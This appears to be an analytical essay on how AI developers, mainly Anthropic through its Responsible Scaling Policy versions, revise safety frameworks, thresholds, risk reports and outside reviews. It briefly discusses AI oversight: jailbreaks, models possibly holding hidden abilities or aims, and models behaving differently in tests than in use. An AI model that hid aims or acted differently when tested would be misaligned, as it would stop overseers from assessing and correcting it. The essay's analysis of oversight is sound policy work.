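An AI company that discovers a false assumption in its safety framework needs to be able to change the framework. Otherwise it may keep using tests that no longer measure danger, or paying for safeguards that don't reduce it. But if the company can change any rule whenever it likes, the framework doesn't commit it to much, since the company will be most tempted to change a rule when following it becomes expensive.

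Even honest corrections can weaken a framework. Suppose ten of its rules are too strict and ten are too lax. The strict rules delay products, so staff notice eight of them. A lax rule causes no trouble until there is an accident, so staff notice only two of those. If the company corrects every mistake it notices, it will loosen eight rules and tighten two, leaving eight that are too lax and two that are too strict.

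Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best framework for studying this problem because it is the oldest of its kind and Anthropic publishes a log of the changes.

### Nine versions in three years

The first version, from September 2023, called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later. If it couldn't provide the safeguards a model required, it was supposed to pause.

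Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the newest version that Anthropic listed on 2 December. Its change log gives most of this history:

| Version | Main changes | Anthropic's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaces fixed tests with a general case that a model is far from a threshold; allows six months between full assessments, not three | Fixed tests go out of date, and frequent testing left less time for thorough testing |
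| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds thresholds; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Thresholds don't fall naturally into levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | No longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders | Theft by insiders adds little to the risk at this level |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the commitment to pause; adds regular risk reports and a list of safety goals | One company can't control the risk from a whole industry |
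| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Revise two thresholds; give outside trustees more power over reviews | Mostly to make the text match what Anthropic intended |

Some changes fitted the rules to what the company was already doing. In October 2024 Anthropic reported several ways it had fallen short in the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and the new version of the policy extended the deadline to six months. Its tests in one area weren't designed to leave the required margin for a sixfold increase in a model's scale, and the new version dropped the sixfold figure. A three-day delay is harmless in itself, and rushed tests may be worse than late ones. But when a company relaxes a rule soon after breaking it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the rule was mistaken or merely inconvenient.

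The timing was also awkward in May 2025, when Anthropic both excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard and activated ASL-3. The company argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it long before the standard applied to any model.

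### Which assumptions failed

In a post accompanying version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that some of its original hopes for it had come true. The policy had pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

Anthropic had also assumed that people could tell when a model crossed a threshold. Instead, it found itself in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

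Another assumption was that governments would act as the danger became clearer. Anthropic had expected to need their help with the strictest safeguards, and had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade them to act. Governments did begin to require companies to publish frameworks, but Anthropic judged that action on safety had been slow and American policy had moved towards competitiveness. Without government help, some of the strictest safeguards looked impossible. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

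The failures made each other worse. Unclear thresholds gave governments weaker evidence to act on, and without government action Anthropic would have had to meet the strictest requirements alone.

Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the existing ASL-3 protections as a commitment but moves stronger security into its industry recommendations. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which the company says are not hard commitments. Regular risk reports are supposed to explain how dangerous the company's models are and why it is going ahead despite the risk.

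### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Critics, including Mowshowitz, see the removal of that commitment as a broken promise. The complaint is serious because people may have relied on the commitment when they joined the company, trusted it or argued against stricter laws. The removal also gives them a reason to doubt the new commitments.

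The old promise had an exception, however. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version widened this to cover a rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was binding. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

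They were initially negative about version 3.0 but came to think it was better than the alternatives. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind its rivals, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. Using the exception would have encouraged the company to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. The old policy also discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

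Williams and Freund are right that a weak commitment made honestly is better than a strong one that nobody intends to keep. But Anthropic could have kept the promise and let an outside body decide when a rival's conduct justified an exception. The old exception was weak mainly because the company that wanted to use it would also judge whether it applied. Perhaps no suitable body existed in February 2026, but Anthropic could at least have published the evidence it would require before using the exception.

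The argument for version 3.0 also depends on the assumption that if a careful company paused alone, less careful ones would take the lead and the world would be less safe. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It promises to delay its models if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier can show that catastrophic risk is contained. These conditions are useful, but Anthropic decides whether they hold, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

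Anthropic partly paused in November 2026. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This shows that a company may pause without having promised to. But it can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and stopping general release doesn't by itself stop it from using new models internally.

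### What now prompts a review

Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must also analyse a model separately when it releases one significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. An outside reviewer must examine any report that covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and has redactions that would stop readers from judging its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint most of Anthropic's directors, can request an outside review at other times.

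These rules concern Anthropic's models, and changing the policy itself is simpler. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new version and record the differences by the day it takes effect. The procedure is the same whether a change tightens or loosens the policy.

Regular reviews can find failures that a company has missed, as Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. A commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier and retroactively raised its rating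 of that risk, though to no higher than "low".

The gap shows the value and the weakness of reporting. The policy requires Anthropic to disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, and Anthropic disclosed this one. But for 11 months, part of its case for safety had rested on filters that were not running everywhere, and the February report came out during that time.

Anthropic is fairly open about other weaknesses in the August report, and its listed limitations include the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. Claude, Anthropic's own AI, also reviewed the risk assessment, and the report includes its review. This might catch errors in the reasoning, but a model with hidden aims would be a poor judge of whether the company had overlooked those aims.

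Outside reviewers have publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. For the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But if a company can block publication, readers have to wonder whether there are reviews they never see. Version 3.4 limits this power for the outside reviews it requires by letting reviewers publish anything except confidential information.

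### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research shows how hard it can be to revise a rule without appearing to avoid it. Until February 2026, the company had to make a detailed case for safety once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, defined as compressing two years of AI progress into one.

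Anthropic then revised the definition in April and again in July. The current version is met only if the company observes or expects AI abilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has observed over an extended period without such help. If abilities improve ninefold in a normal year, doubling the rate means two years of improvement in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9). Automated research must also plausibly account for much of the change, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

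The July revision settled how the threshold applies when AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose a chip shortage halves the pace of progress and AI tools double it again. Progress would return to its normal rate, so the threshold would not be met. Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, and here progress might continue at the same rate. That makes sense, but if the shortage ended, the pace could double very quickly with no further improvement in the tools.

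In the August report, the company put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Both statements can be true, which shows that a sharp threshold settles little when the quantity is so uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the range around METR's later estimate went as low as about 1.3.

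METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The next day, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interpreted METR's broader findings as showing that Anthropic had now crossed it.

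On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it stated in a filing for its share sale that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that these statements are compatible, because the first is about one model and the second about the company's progress.

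The word "expect" improves the threshold because it allowed Anthropic to act on a forecast without waiting for confirmation. Williams and Freund's point about incentives may also help to explain the announcement. Crossing the threshold no longer obliges the company to pause, so it has less reason to avoid admitting it, although a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose such a crossing.

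However, the rule for outside review applies when a *model* crosses the threshold, so it's unclear whether a determination about future models triggers it. Outsiders also can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but readers still can't use the redacted evidence to judge the decision.

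### Other companies and the EU

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to lower its safety requirements if a rival releases a model with dangerous abilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This is much better than an unrestricted right to loosen the requirements, but OpenAI judges for itself whether the conditions are met.

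Google DeepMind's framework from September 2025 calls for an update at least once a year, and sooner if the company has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without giving reasons.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires similar habits of the companies that sign it. They must reassess their frameworks at least once a year after putting a model on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework has become inadequate. For every update, they must write a change log explaining how and why they changed the framework, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

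The code makes unannounced changes harder, but a company can loosen a rule if it gives a reason and the result still meets the code. Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet legal requirements, so it can drop a promise from its voluntary policy without necessarily changing what it has promised regulators.

### Safety cases that update

An ordinary safety case describes a system as it was at the time of writing. Some researchers propose dynamic safety cases, which link each claim to a live indicator, much as UL 4600 requires for self-driving cars. When an indicator passes its limit, software flags the claim and every conclusion that depends on it for review.

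This could have caught Anthropic's missing filters, for example. The claim would be that every conversation passes through the filters, and the indicator would compare the total number of conversations with the number the filters had checked. Contractors had 133 million unfiltered conversations in about 11 months, or roughly 400,000 a day, so the two counts should have differed from the first day. But this works only if the total includes contractors' conversations. If engineers had forgotten about contractors when they built both the filters and the counter, the two counts would have matched.

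Maintaining the indicators also takes staff time. If a case has 200 indicators and each takes one day a month to maintain, the company needs about ten full-time engineers before anybody investigates an alarm. Some of the most important claims also have no obvious indicator. For example, a company can't directly count hidden aims the way it can count filtered conversations every minute.

For claims like that, the proposal by Jackson and colleagues to track assumptions may be more useful. After reading about peralice's cheating experiment, for example, an analyst should record less confidence that models behave the same way in tests and in use, then recheck every conclusion that relies on that assumption. This takes judgement, and a busy team could easily let the record go out of date. Tracking also doesn't determine what the company must do when confidence falls, so the framework has to specify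 that in advance.

### Rules for changing the rules

These cases suggest five ways to let a company correct its framework without making its promises meaningless. Companies have tried parts of all five:

| Design choice | Tried so far | Still only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the triggers for a review in advance | Anthropic's regular reports and its separate analyses of new models | Reopening a safety claim automatically when an indicator passes its limit |
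| Make loosening harder than tightening | OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards | An outsider's consent before any loosening |
| Publish reasons | Change logs | Publishing enough evidence for outsiders to check the reasons |
| Let an outsider force a review | The trust's right to request one at Anthropic | Auditing and embedded evaluators that the law requires |
| Leave time to act before the next model | Anthropic's voluntary pause in general releases | A waiting period set by law |

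Loosening a safety rule calls for more caution than tightening one, because a rule that becomes too lax could contribute to a catastrophe, while one that stays too strict for three months costs money. A company could therefore tighten a rule at once but give notice, perhaps 30 days, before loosening one. With that notice period, Anthropic could not have excluded insiders from the threats covered by its security standard on 14 May 2025 and relied on the change that month.

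Somebody would have to decide which changes count as loosening, and companies can disguise a loosening as a clarification. Even without any disguise, it's debatable whether Anthropic's July revision loosened or tightened its research threshold. An outside body could settle such disputes. The trust is a plausible candidate, but Anthropic's board currently only has to consult it about changes to the policy.

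Anthropic has made a small start with its Roadmap. In its policy, the company says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target date of each goal that the company has completed or substantially changed. It shows, for example, that Anthropic aimed to beat its outside testers at finding jailbreaks by January 2027 and reported success in October 2026. This record would make it easier to spot if the company had quietly lowered the goal before reporting success.

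Giving reviewers enough time is harder, because even good advice about one model is less useful if the company is already relying on the next. The August report covered models as of 15 July, and METR's two reviews of it appeared on 20 October and 5 November, 97 and 113 days later. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, before either review, and Mythos 5.2 four days after the second.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests a law covering risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and the overall pace of development. The plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor. The wait would restrict internal use, which a pause in public releases can leave untouched.

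If a 60-day wait had begun when Anthropic published the August report, it would have ended before either of METR's reviews appeared. A 90-day wait would have ended one week after the second review. Evaluators who already work inside a company could probably report sooner, so the wait and the embedded evaluators make more sense together. Someone would also need the power to extend the wait if the evaluators found a serious problem, because otherwise the company could let the time run out.
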